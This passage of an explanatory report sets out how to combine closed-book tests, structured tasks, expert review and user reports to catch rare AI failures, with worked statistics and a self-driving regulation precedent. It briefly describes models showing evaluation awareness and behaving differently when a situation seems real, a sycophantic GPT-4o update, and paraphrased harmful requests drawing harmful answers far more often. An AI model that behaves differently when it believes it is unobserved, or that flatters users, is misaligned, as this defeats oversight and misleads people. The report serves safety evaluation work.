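# Combining several evaluations to assess AI systems whose failures are rare

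## Why a single evaluation misses rare failures

To evaluate an AI system, someone chooses inputs, runs the system on them and judges the outputs to find out how it behaves. Developers evaluate a model before they release it, and customers, regulators and outside researchers often run their own evaluations. The result is usually a score, such as the share of questions the system got right. A score works well for measuring anything the system does often.

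A single evaluation is poor at detecting rare failures, which occur in so small a share of uses, or in such narrow circumstances, that routine averages do not show them. These failures still matter because AI systems are used so often. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If each of them used a system once a week, a failure in one use out of 100,000 would occur at least 7,000 times a week.

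Evaluators therefore combine several evaluation methods, four of which are common. A hypothetical assistant that answers patients' questions about their medicines will illustrate how they differ.

- A closed-book test is a set of fixed questions that the system answers from what it has learned, without documents, tools or other people, and that a marker checks against a key or rubric. For the medicines assistant this could be 1,000 questions about maximum daily doses.
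- A structured task is a realistic job with set conditions and a set marking scheme, in which the system must act over several steps or deal with a person. An actor plays a patient who wants a repeat prescription and mentions halfway through that she is pregnant. The assistant fails if it carries on as before.
- Expert review is judgement by qualified people who read the system's outputs or probe it freely. Two pharmacists read 300 conversations, then spend an afternoon trying to get dangerous advice out of the assistant.
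- A user report is any signal that users send about a failure, from a thumbs-down to a bug report or a formal incident report. A patient complains that the assistant told him to double his dose.

In an afternoon, the pharmacists may well find a failure, but they won't learn how often patients will encounter it. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes this distinction from traditional software engineering. Testers looking for faults deliberately pick hard or suspicious cases, but estimating reliability requires cases that resemble actual use. A count of faults is a poor guide to reliability. In a classic study of nine large IBM products, which Zhao cites, about a third of the known faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred of those faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 a year, while removing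 a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

An evaluation can miss a failure for three reasons. The failure may be too rare to appear in the sample. It may be common, but only in circumstances that the test doesn't include. Or it may appear in the tested outputs, but the grader (the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure) doesn't recognise it. Whoever plans the evaluation needs to know which reason applies, because running more trials helps only when the failure is too rare for the sample.

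### Too infrequent for the sample

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each use, and that a test consists of n independent trials from the same kind of use. One trial passes without a failure with probability 1 − p. All n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails on 1 in 100,000 requests, the chance that it passes all 1,000 questions in a test is 0.99999 to the power of 1,000, or about 99%. If its users then make 10 million requests a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the same mismatch in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions daily. Even a test that perfectly resembles real use can therefore miss failures that will occur after release, which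 is why the researchers try to forecast beyond the sample.

The table applies the formula to several rates and test sizes. The 520 trials in the first column match the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests that many developers use.

| True failure rate | 520 trials | 1,000 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
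| 1 in 1,000 | 40.6% | 63.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.1% | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

A test of ordinary size usually catches a failure that happens once in a hundred uses, but almost always misses one that happens once in 100,000.

When a test shows no failures, the evaluator still needs to know how high the true failure rate could be. The usual answer is the 95% upper limit, which is the failure rate p at which n trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it holds well once n is above about 30. No failures in 1,000 trials puts the upper limit near 3 in 1,000.

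Drug researchers rely on the rule. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, used it to calculate that if none of 1,250 patients had a liver event, the rate would lie below 2.4 per 1,000. The investigators expected about 16 such events in that population anyway, so they added a comparison group instead of relying on a count of zero. For AI, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security vendor's laboratory, calculates that finding no harmful outputs in 520 prompts gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.57%, or 1 in 174. That result is informative, but it is also compatible with 57,000 failures in a day of 10 million uses, if those uses resembled the test.

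The best-known worked example is about self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a trial. If R is the probability of driving a mile without a fatal failure, then n miles without a death give confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R). With C at 95% and R at 99.9999989%, n is 275 million miles. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 0.0000000109 is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

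The 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died. Kalra and Paddock calculated that to estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles over some 400 years and record about 96 deaths. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025, still short of 275 million. Some of those miles may not count, because a fleet that receives updates changes somewhat from year to year, and Zhao points out that a change to the software can invalidate earlier evidence.

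For language models too, measuring a failure rate takes far more trials than ruling one out. About 300,000 trials without a failure are enough to lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 1 in 100,000. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000, with a standard error one-tenth that size, takes about 10 million trials.

This arithmetic assumes independent trials, but test questions often come in families of paraphrases. A system that passes one member of a family will probably pass the rest, so the rest add little information. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides the number of questions, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, a test keeps about 29% of its nominal size. A thousand questions then count as roughly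 290 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures rises from 3 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. Kaur treats the correction as a first approximation, but correlation within families clearly raises the limit.

### Common, but in circumstances the test lacks

The p in the formula is the failure rate among the inputs that the test draws from. If those inputs include none of the circumstances in which the system fails, p is zero, and the chance of seeing a failure, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, remains zero however many questions of the same kind are added.

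A model's rare failures can cluster in very narrow circumstances. Kim and colleagues turned school-level mathematics problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, then generated about 100,000 variants of each. One template asks how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, at its low reasoning setting, got nearly all the variants right, but 82% of its errors were on those in which the blue fraction was 2/7. On two other templates, two other models made 86% and 81% of their errors on a single value. The model would probably pass a fixed test that asked the golf ball question with one half instead of 2/7. These were small models doing arithmetic, so the percentages should not be applied to medical advice or computer security, but they are evidence against assuming that failures are spread evenly and at random.

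Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a text-similarity measure, prompts within the sets scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real queries. Kaur concedes that attacks should look different from these queries, which came from ordinary use. The test prompts may be close to what real attackers type, but nobody knows, because there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Kaur notes that without some argument linking the test's inputs to those of actual use, a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment.

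Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues observe in *Reality Check* (2025) that most benchmarks for generative AI score single query-response pairs independently. A failure that takes twenty turns to develop cannot appear in such a test. Real use is even harder to reproduce. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from deployment, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves badly only when it takes the situation to be real, an evaluator cannot create that condition just by writing more questions.

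### Present in the outputs, but unrecognised

In the earlier invented example of a medicines assistant, a patient writes that he feels fine and plans to stop taking his insulin, and asks what his usual dose was. The assistant gives the correct dose and congratulates him on his decision. A grader whose key lists only doses marks the answer correct, so the score goes up even though the test captured the failure. Something similar happened with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered users. OpenAI had no release test dedicated to measuring flattery.

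If the grader recognises a share s of the failures, each trial yields a recorded failure with probability s × p, and the chance of recording at least one falls to 1 − (1 − sp)ⁿ. The upper limit on the failure rate after a clean result rises from 3/n to 3/(sn). A grader who catches half the failures raises a limit of 3 in 1,000 to 6 in 1,000, the same effect as halving the number of questions. If the grader catches none, a clean result sets no limit. The test's own results don't show s, so somebody has to measure it separately, for instance by giving the grader outputs that contain known failures.

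Medical reviewers have long had a version of this check. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, and how many patients the investigators followed and for how long. Published AI evaluations usually report how much testing was done. How well the grader detects failures is at least as important, since a longer test cannot make up for a grader that cannot recognize the failure.

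### Averages, messages and users

Even when an evaluation detects rare failures, its average can hide them. In an invented example, 1% of an assistant's users write in a minority language, and the assistant fails on 20% of their requests and 1% of everyone else's. If all users make equally many requests, the average failure rate is 1.19%. An update then lowers the majority's failure rate to 0.8% but doubles the minority's to 40%. The average is still 1.19%, so a developer who tracks only the average would see no change.

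Zhao argues that a system has no single reliability. Two people can use the same program and face different probabilities of failure if one often sends inputs that trigger a fault and the other rarely does. Upper limits on the failure rate should therefore be computed separately for each group of users. The rule of three applies to subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If 50 of 1,000 failure-free test conversations were in the minority language, the upper limit for those users is 3/50, or 6%, compared with 0.3% for the test as a whole.

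Prevalence, the share of uses in which a failure occurs, also depends on what counts as one use. In another invented example, a failure occurs in 1 message out of 10,000, and each user sends 1,000 messages a year. If every message carries the same risk, about 9.5% of users (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) see the failure at least once in the year. If instead one user in 1,000 has a 10% risk on every message and the rest have none, the prevalence per message is still 1 in 10,000, but only 0.1% of users see the failure, about a hundred times each. An evaluator who knows only the prevalence per message cannot tell whether the failure affects many users once or a few users repeatedly.

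Published results do not always allow the conversion. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, which reports Anthropic's test results for the model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts (1.2%) had drawn at least one response worse than a fixed refusal. Users receive individual responses, but the failure rate across all 1,640 responses cannot be calculated because the card does not say how many were worse than the refusal.

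The unit matters most when someone can keep trying. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider an AI agent that must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task. Evaluators start it at each milestone ten times, and all forty attempts fail. They want 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the whole task in deployment is at most 1 in 100. They can keep that assurance for at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent does no better at a milestone in deployment than in the test, which the forty failures do not establish.

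## Listing the failures and planning which evaluation could see each

Before running any tests, an evaluator can list the failures that would matter and work out which evaluations would detect each one. The list can be a table with a row for each failure and a column for each instrument (any one method of evaluation, such as a closed-book test or expert review). An instrument's coverage is the set of failures it would probably detect if they existed, and its blind spots are those it would probably miss however well people ran it. If every instrument has a blind spot in the same row, the programme will miss that failure. The table lets the evaluator notice this gap before users encounter the failure.

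### Making the list

Failures that have already happened are the easiest to list. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, under a policy that did not exist, and a tribunal held the airline liable. Any company whose chatbot answers questions about refunds can add that failure to its own list. Bajaj (2026) describes the case in *Evaluation Blindness* and analyses 36 public incidents. He warns that such collections over-represent severe failures, because minor ones rarely reach a court or regulator. The collections also omit failures that nobody noticed.

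Experts can identify failures that have not happened yet. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, recommends going through the system's features and asking how each could fail, then asking which risks the existing safeguards leave open and what would happen if those safeguards failed. The answers depend heavily on the product. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact. The same tendency can lead a customer-service chatbot to invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to payments may refund the wrong amount. The experts should include both people who run the system and people who know its subject, since a doctor will think of missed symptoms but probably not of faulty servers.

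The third source is an analysis of who the users are, what they ask for and how long they stay. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe long interactions in which risk builds up across messages or false information enters a memory that the system consults later. The paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate prevalence, so the evaluator can use it to add rows to the table but not to fill in rates. The evaluator can at least check usage logs to see whether this product's users have long conversations.

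Each row should describe the circumstances as well as the failure. "Gives bad medical advice" is too broad. A test might catch bad advice about doses but miss bad advice about chest pain, and then the cell for that test can't be filled with a single answer.

### Severity, tolerable prevalence and number of uses

Each failure then needs entries for severity, tolerable prevalence and expected number of uses. Severity is the harm the failure would cause if nobody caught it in time. Tolerable prevalence is the largest share of uses in which the operator could accept the failure. Multiplying that share by the expected number of uses gives the largest number of cases the operator could accept.

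Tolerable prevalence is the hardest of these to set. Singapore AISI suggests treating some failures as unacceptable whatever the system's overall performance, so the developer must fix any case found in testing and retest. For other failures, evaluators can compare the system with its previous version, similar products or people doing the same job. The rule for unacceptable failures doesn't specify how much testing to do. No finite test can show that a rate is zero, so evaluators must set a tolerable rate even for these failures before they can choose the size of the test.

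Bajaj proposes fixed limits, from 1 failure per 1,000 requests for uses such as medical triage up to 100 per 1,000 for experiments. A critical failure counts as three and a low-severity one as half. Even the strictest limit is very loose for a busy system, because it would permit 333 critical failures in a month with a million requests. The paper's worked example wrongly puts a credit-decision system at 50% of its allowance after one critical and one high-severity failure in 100,000 requests, when Bajaj's formula gives 5%. Weighting failures by severity is reasonable, but the limits need a better justification than the paper gives.

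Our worked example is an invented health-advice assistant that handles a million conversations a month. Its evaluators list four possible failures. An earlier version once gave a patient a wrong dose from memory. A nurse on the team warns that patients may mention their worst symptom last, so the assistant could miss an emergency late in a long conversation. In the logs, many users state a false belief and ask the assistant to confirm it. Finally, an engineer points out that one type of server, which handles a tenth of the traffic, might corrupt the assistant's output. The figures in the table are also invented.

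| Failure | Worst likely harm | Conversations a month in which it could occur | Tolerable prevalence in those conversations | Cases a month at that prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose recalled from memory | Serious injury | 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 |
| Emergency missed late in a long conversation | Death | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Agreement with a user's false belief | Abandoned treatment | 20,000 | 1 in 200 | 100 |
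| Corrupted output from one type of server | Confusion, delay | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

The missed emergency is the worst of the four failures, yet its tolerable prevalence is ten times that of the wrong dose. The operator can allow this only because emergencies late in a conversation are fifty times rarer than questions about doses. If long conversations became more common, the same prevalence would lead to more deaths, and the operator would have to lower the tolerable prevalence.

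### Four questions for each cell

For each combination of failure and instrument, the evaluator asks:

1. Does the instrument reach the circumstances in which the failure occurs?
2. Does it run enough trials?
3. Would the grader recognise the failure?
4. Would the finding reach whoever decides what to do about it?

The first three fit into the earlier formula for recording a rare failure, with one change. The failure rate p becomes r × q, where r is the share of trials that contain the triggering circumstances and q the chance that the system fails in them. With s, as before, for the chance that the grader recognises the failure, n independent trials record at least one with probability

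1 − (1 − r·q·s)ⁿ

Splitting p is useful because an evaluator can often change r a great deal, while q belongs to the system.

Suppose clinicians read 2,000 of the health assistant's ordinary conversations. One conversation in 1,000 contains a late emergency (r = 0.001), so the sample contains only two on average. The assistant misses one late emergency in ten (q = 0.1), and a clinician reading quickly notices half of the misses (s = 0.5). The chance of recording a miss in any one conversation is the product of these rates, 0.00005, and the chance of recording at least one in the whole sample is about 10%.

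Now suppose actors play patients in 50 conversations and describe an emergency late in each one. With r = 1, q = 0.1 and s = 0.9 (the marker knows exactly what to look for), the chance of recording at least one miss is about 99%. A 95% chance requires 32 conversations in the role-play but about 60,000 in the reading exercise, almost entirely because r is much lower there.

A bug that strikes only stale sessions, which users reopen after a break, has r = 0 in any test that opens a fresh session each time, so adding trials cannot help. (A real case comes up under user reports.)

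Since q is unknown before the test, the planner can use the lowest failure rate that she would be unwilling to miss. The 50 role-plays would almost certainly catch an assistant that misses one emergency in ten, but would have only a 4% chance of catching one that misses one in 1,000, the most the operator can tolerate. If all 50 pass, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/(0.9 × 50), or about 7%, which could still mean 67 missed emergencies a month. Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,300 role-plays without a recorded failure.

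The formula also holds only if the grader's misses are random. In another invented case, a grader catches every missed heart attack but no missed strokes, and the two failures are equally common. The average s is 0.5, and with q = 0.1 the formula gives a 92% chance that 50 role-plays will record a failure. But the chance of recording a missed stroke is zero, so heart attacks and strokes need separate rows. In general, a row needs splitting whenever the grader is good at catching one kind of failure in it and very bad at catching another.

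The fourth question is about the organisation, so it is not part of the formula. Bajaj's list of operational failures includes alerts that reach the wrong team or no team. For each cell, the planner should be able to name the person who will receive a finding and say whether that person can delay a release or order a repair.

### The table for the health assistant

The evaluators are considering four evaluations. The closed-book test has 2,000 questions about doses. The structured task consists of 50 conversations in which an actor states a false belief early on and describes the signs of a heart attack after forty messages. In ten of them, she also asks about a dose. The developer runs both on its own test servers, which are a different type from the faulty one. After a first release, clinicians read 2,000 randomly chosen conversations, and the company collects a month of user reports from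 a million conversations.

Each cell gives r and s, followed by the chance that the instrument records the failure at least once. The assumed values of q are ten to a hundred times the tolerable prevalences, so the table shows only whether the instruments would catch failures that are far too common. These figures are also invented.

| Failure | Closed-book test (n = 2,000) | Structured task (n = 50) | Expert review (n = 2,000) | User reports (n = 1,000,000) |
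|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose (q = 0.002) | r = 1, s = 1: **98%** | r = 0.2, s = 0.9: **2%** | r = 0.05, s = 0.8: **15%** | r = 0.05, s = 0.01: **63%** |
| Missed emergency (q = 0.1) | r = 0: **0%** | r = 1, s = 0.9: **99%** | r = 0.001, s = 0.5: **10%** | r = 0.001, s = 0.005: **39%** |
| Agreement with false belief (q = 0.05) | r = 0: **0%** | r = 1, s = 0.8: **87%** | r = 0.02, s = 0.5: **63%** | r = 0.02, s = 0.0001: **10%** |
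| Corrupted output (q = 0.001) | r = 0: **0%** | r = 0: **0%** | r = 0.1, s = 1: **18%** | r = 0.1, s = 0.05: **99%** |

The closed-book test detects dose errors well but can't detect the other three failures, because its questions contain no long conversations or false beliefs and never reach the faulty servers. Doubling its length would raise the 98% slightly and leave the three zeros unchanged. The same money would be better spent on almost any other evaluation.

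User reports cover by far the most trials, but s is tiny. It is lowest for agreement with a false belief, because users who are told they are right have no reason to complain. The assistant in the example does this 1,000 times a month, and the chance of even one report is 10%. Long use may lower s further. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that repeated satisfactory use can increase people's reliance on a system faster than is warranted, while severe failures may be too rare to correct that reliance.

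Corrupted output is easy for anyone to recognise, so we can expect users to send about five reports a month, with a 99% chance of at least one. But if the support desk passes only one in ten to the engineers, they can expect one report every two months, and the chance that they receive any in the first month falls to 39%. The easiest improvement in this case is to the support desk's procedure, which someone who asked only the first three questions would have missed.

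Before release, only the closed-book test and the structured task are available, and both have a zero for corrupted output. Bajaj calls this condition evaluation blindness, when a system is failing but every measurement in place gives the same values as it would for a healthy system. Bajaj distinguishes incidental blindness, where a suitable measurement is possible but nobody has set it up, from structural blindness, where nothing in the available signals could reveal the failure.

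The server fault is a case of incidental blindness. If the developer sends the 2,000 dose questions to the faulty type of server, r rises from 0 to 1 and the chance of catching the corruption rises from 0 to 86%. The developer can do this without suspecting that server in advance by running the test on every type it uses. Overcoming structural blindness would require new data. If the company's records end with the conversation, it can't tell from them whether a patient who heard that he was right went on to stop his treatment, so someone would have to contact patients afterwards.

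Bajaj's definition is more useful than the statistics that accompany it. Bajaj classes 19 of the paper's 36 public incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that no alert fired and people discovered them through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. Bajaj assigned these labels alone. A second annotator checked 20 incidents, but only for the class of failure. The class described as always silent also differs between the abstract and the body. An evaluator should not assume when planning that half of all failures will be silent.

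### The precedent from automated driving

Vehicle regulators have faced a similar planning problem for years. Road driving alone cannot settle whether a self-driving car is safe, as Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles shows, so regulators combine several kinds of evidence. *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (DGITM, 2023), from the French transport ministry, lists the main pillars of this approach as audit, simulation, track tests and tests in real conditions. The 2026 rules add monitoring of vehicles in service.

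Each pillar makes up for a weakness in another:

- An audit examines how the manufacturer manages safety. It can uncover a missing procedure, but it involves no driving.
- Simulation can repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times without hurting anyone, so both r and n can be high. The results are worth little if the simulated car behaves differently from the real one, and the new rules therefore require manufacturers to show that their virtual tools are credible.
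- Track tests use a real car in staged scenes. In an early version of the method, which The Brake Report's *New Assessment and Testing Methodology for Vehicle Type Approval (3 of 3)* describes, these were scenes that are technically difficult, representative of real traffic and likely to cause severe injury if the system fails. Testers also used the track to check the simulation. Staging takes time, which keeps n small.
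- Road tests put the car in traffic that nobody has scripted. The early version used them partly to show that the manufacturer had not tuned the system to particular test scenes. Testers have the least control here, and a rare hazard appears only by chance.
- In-service monitoring covers far more driving than any test, but by then the public is exposed to the failures it detects.

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes international vehicle rules, took up the method in stages. In June 2021 it adopted a master document as a reference, according to *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM)* (2021) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks these rules. In November 2024 it endorsed guidelines that combined the test methods with safety requirements (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Binding rules followed on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules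 clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that manufacturers must demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and real-world trials. According to the summary of the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, they must also document a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system can drive safely.

The forum adopted identical rules under two treaties. GlobalAutoRegs lists them as UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a 1998 agreement. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no such provision. UN News reported that the rules were expected to enter into force about a month after the vote, but The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted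 for self-driving cars*, an AFP story, quotes the secretary of the responsible working party as expecting them to start in January 2027. The January date is probably safer to plan around because it comes from a named official close to the drafting.

The rules also deal with the fourth question. Draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises includes templates for in-service reports and thresholds that define a critical occurrence, so a manufacturer knows in advance which events it must report. Developers of other AI systems could copy this fairly directly.

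Adoption shows that governments agree on the combination, but it is too soon to know how many failures it catches. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation's advocacy director warns against reading the rules as final proof of the technology. Driving is also an easier case in one respect, since a collision is hard to overlook. When an assistant confirms a patient's mistake, there is no such obvious sign of failure, so its evaluators will have to spend much more of their effort on detecting failures.

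### Keeping the list open

The formula works only for failures that someone has thought to list. A list from past incidents leaves out whatever nobody reported, experts tend to imagine failures in their own field, and usage logs cover only the users the system has had so far. If all three sources miss a failure, it has no row in the table, which can still look complete.

Evaluators can design tests to catch failures they didn't expect. Expert reviewers can read some of the conversations before they see the list, so that it doesn't influence what they notice. Grading forms can include an "other" category with space for a description, because a grader who can choose only among four known failures has to mislabel a fifth or ignore it. Singapore AISI also recommends starting with a small sample to find early problems before scaling up, since adding a new row is still easy at that stage.

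When a new failure turns up, the evaluators should add a row, fill in every column and ask why each instrument missed it. The reason often applies to other failures too. If the tests missed corrupted output because they ran on the developer's own servers, they may also have missed other failures that occur only in the live product. Singapore AISI advises testing through the same access that users have, with the same tools, filters and memory. The evaluators should also review the rows whenever the product changes, such as when it gets a new model or a new group of users, because the change can alter r and q even if the tests stay the same.

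The vehicle regulators are similarly keeping their framework open to revision. Their working group on automated driving has asked for authority to draft amendments to both sets of rules. GlobalAutoRegs lists a follow-up session for December 2026, with in-service monitoring on the agenda.

No procedure can guarantee a complete list, but the overlap between the failures that different instruments find gives some idea of how many remain undiscovered (see the section on measuring misses). In the invented health example, suppose a pharmacist reading without the list notices that the assistant has misread a child's age of 18 months as 18 years and recommended an adult dose. The closed-book test had 2,000 questions about doses, but all gave ages in years, so r was zero. Adding fifty questions with ages in months would cover this case.

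## Closed-book tests and failures too rare to appear in them

Closed-book tests work well when a failure depends only on the question, as wrong doses did in the invented health example. Questions and answer keys are easy to reuse, and a program can usually mark the answers, so evaluators can run thousands of trials and repeat them on every new version.

Reusing the questions also makes comparisons between versions more precise. Suppose (another invented case) that an old version gets 40 of 2,000 questions wrong and a new version gets 30 wrong. If the two had answered different questions, the difference of 10 would have a standard error of about 8 and could easily be due to chance. If they answered the same questions, the difference depends only on those that exactly one version got wrong. If both fail on 25, the old version alone on 15 and the new version alone on 5, the standard error is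 the square root of 15 + 5, or about 4.5, and the improvement is probably real.

### What a score can hide

A model may have seen a test's questions in training, which researchers call contamination, and can then recall answers it could not have worked out. The answer key may also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, had both faults. It isn't strictly a closed-book test, because the model works on existing code, but its problems and marking are just as fixed. The Decoder describes OpenAI's February 2026 audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had test cases that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set, even if all the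 others are sound.

These faults can reinforce each other. A model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce whatever detail a flawed test case requires and pass, while a model that solves the problem independently fails.

Errors in the answer key are especially troublesome when real failures are rare. If 1% of the answers in the key to a 2,000-question dose test are wrong, a perfect assistant records 20 failures, and one that makes four real errors records about 24. A reviewer can check those 24 by hand fairly quickly, but will miss any question on which the assistant and the key give the same wrong dose.

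A test can also become saturated, which means that nearly every system gets almost the best possible score (zero, for a test that counts failures). *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that recorded no "misgrading" by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 trials. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1 in 930. If a successor also had no failures, the test could not show whether it was a hundred times more reliable or slightly worse.

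Finally, the test involves no user and no tools, which is partly why it could not detect three of the four failures in the health example. The methods below apply only to failures that questions like the test's could trigger but that haven't yet appeared.

### Asking the same question many times

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing each at random, with some candidates more likely than others. The same question can therefore get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a newly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A test that takes one answer per question gives almost no information about this probability. The obvious way to estimate it is to ask the question many times and count the failures.

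Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this with 313 harmful requests from a public test called StrongREJECT. They first took one "greedy" answer to each request, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Then they sampled 10,000 answers to each request and had another model judge them. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

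| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

When each model answers each request once, the last four models are nearly indistinguishable, since 1.6% is five requests and 0.3% is one. Repeated sampling separates them clearly. On the first sample, Phi-4 gave harmful answers to three requests and Llama-3.1-8B to five, but after 10,000 samples the share of requests that had drawn a harmful answer was nearly three times as high for Llama as for Phi-4.

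Readers should treat the right-hand column with some caution, because it counts a request after a single harmful answer in 10,000. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would put 63% of requests in that column even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Anyone who repeats the exercise should have a person read the flagged answers, at least for requests with only one or two.

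Repeated sampling is also the wrong way to spend a budget if the evaluator wants only the average failure rate. With m questions and k answers to each, the variance of the estimated average is

[Var(p) + E(p(1 − p))/k] / m

where p is the elicitation probability, which varies from question to question. For a fixed total of m × k answers, this is smallest when k = 1, so every answer should go to a new question. Asking again is worthwhile when the evaluator needs to know how the risk is spread. An average of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every question carries that risk, or that one question in 10,000 fails every time. In the latter case the developer can probably find the question and fix the failure.

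An elicitation probability is estimated for one exact wording, so an evaluator who tests one wording per question and finds a tiny probability should not assume that it applies to the question in general. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.4 in 10 million. For a paraphrase with "on account of" in place of "because of" and a few other changes, it was 1.4 in 1,000, or 10,000 times higher. This was the worst of the 25 paraphrases, and picking the highest of several noisy estimates exaggerates the gap. However, direct sampling confirmed that the worst-rated paraphrases drew harmful answers sooner.

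### Forecasting the worst query

Some of the queries that users send after release will have higher elicitation probabilities than any query in the test. Jones and colleagues forecast how high, using only the test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution that describes the largest values in big samples.

The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

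ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher p gives a higher score. The double logarithm stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, so a straight line through the scores can never predict a probability above 1. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For many distributions, extreme value theory implies that far enough into the tail

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

with a negative. Jones and colleagues estimate a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. The query at the top 1-in-n position has S = 1/n, so its forecast score is ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a, and its forecast probability is exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

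Suppose a test has 1,000 queries, so its ten highest scores run from roughly the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that the line passes through p = 0.0001 at the top 1 in 100 and p = 0.001 at the top 1 in 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a drop of a quarter. Because the scores follow a straight line, −ln p falls by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in queries.

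| Position of the query | −ln p | Score ψ | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | −1.64 | 0.006 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | −1.36 | 0.02 |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | −1.07 | 0.05 |

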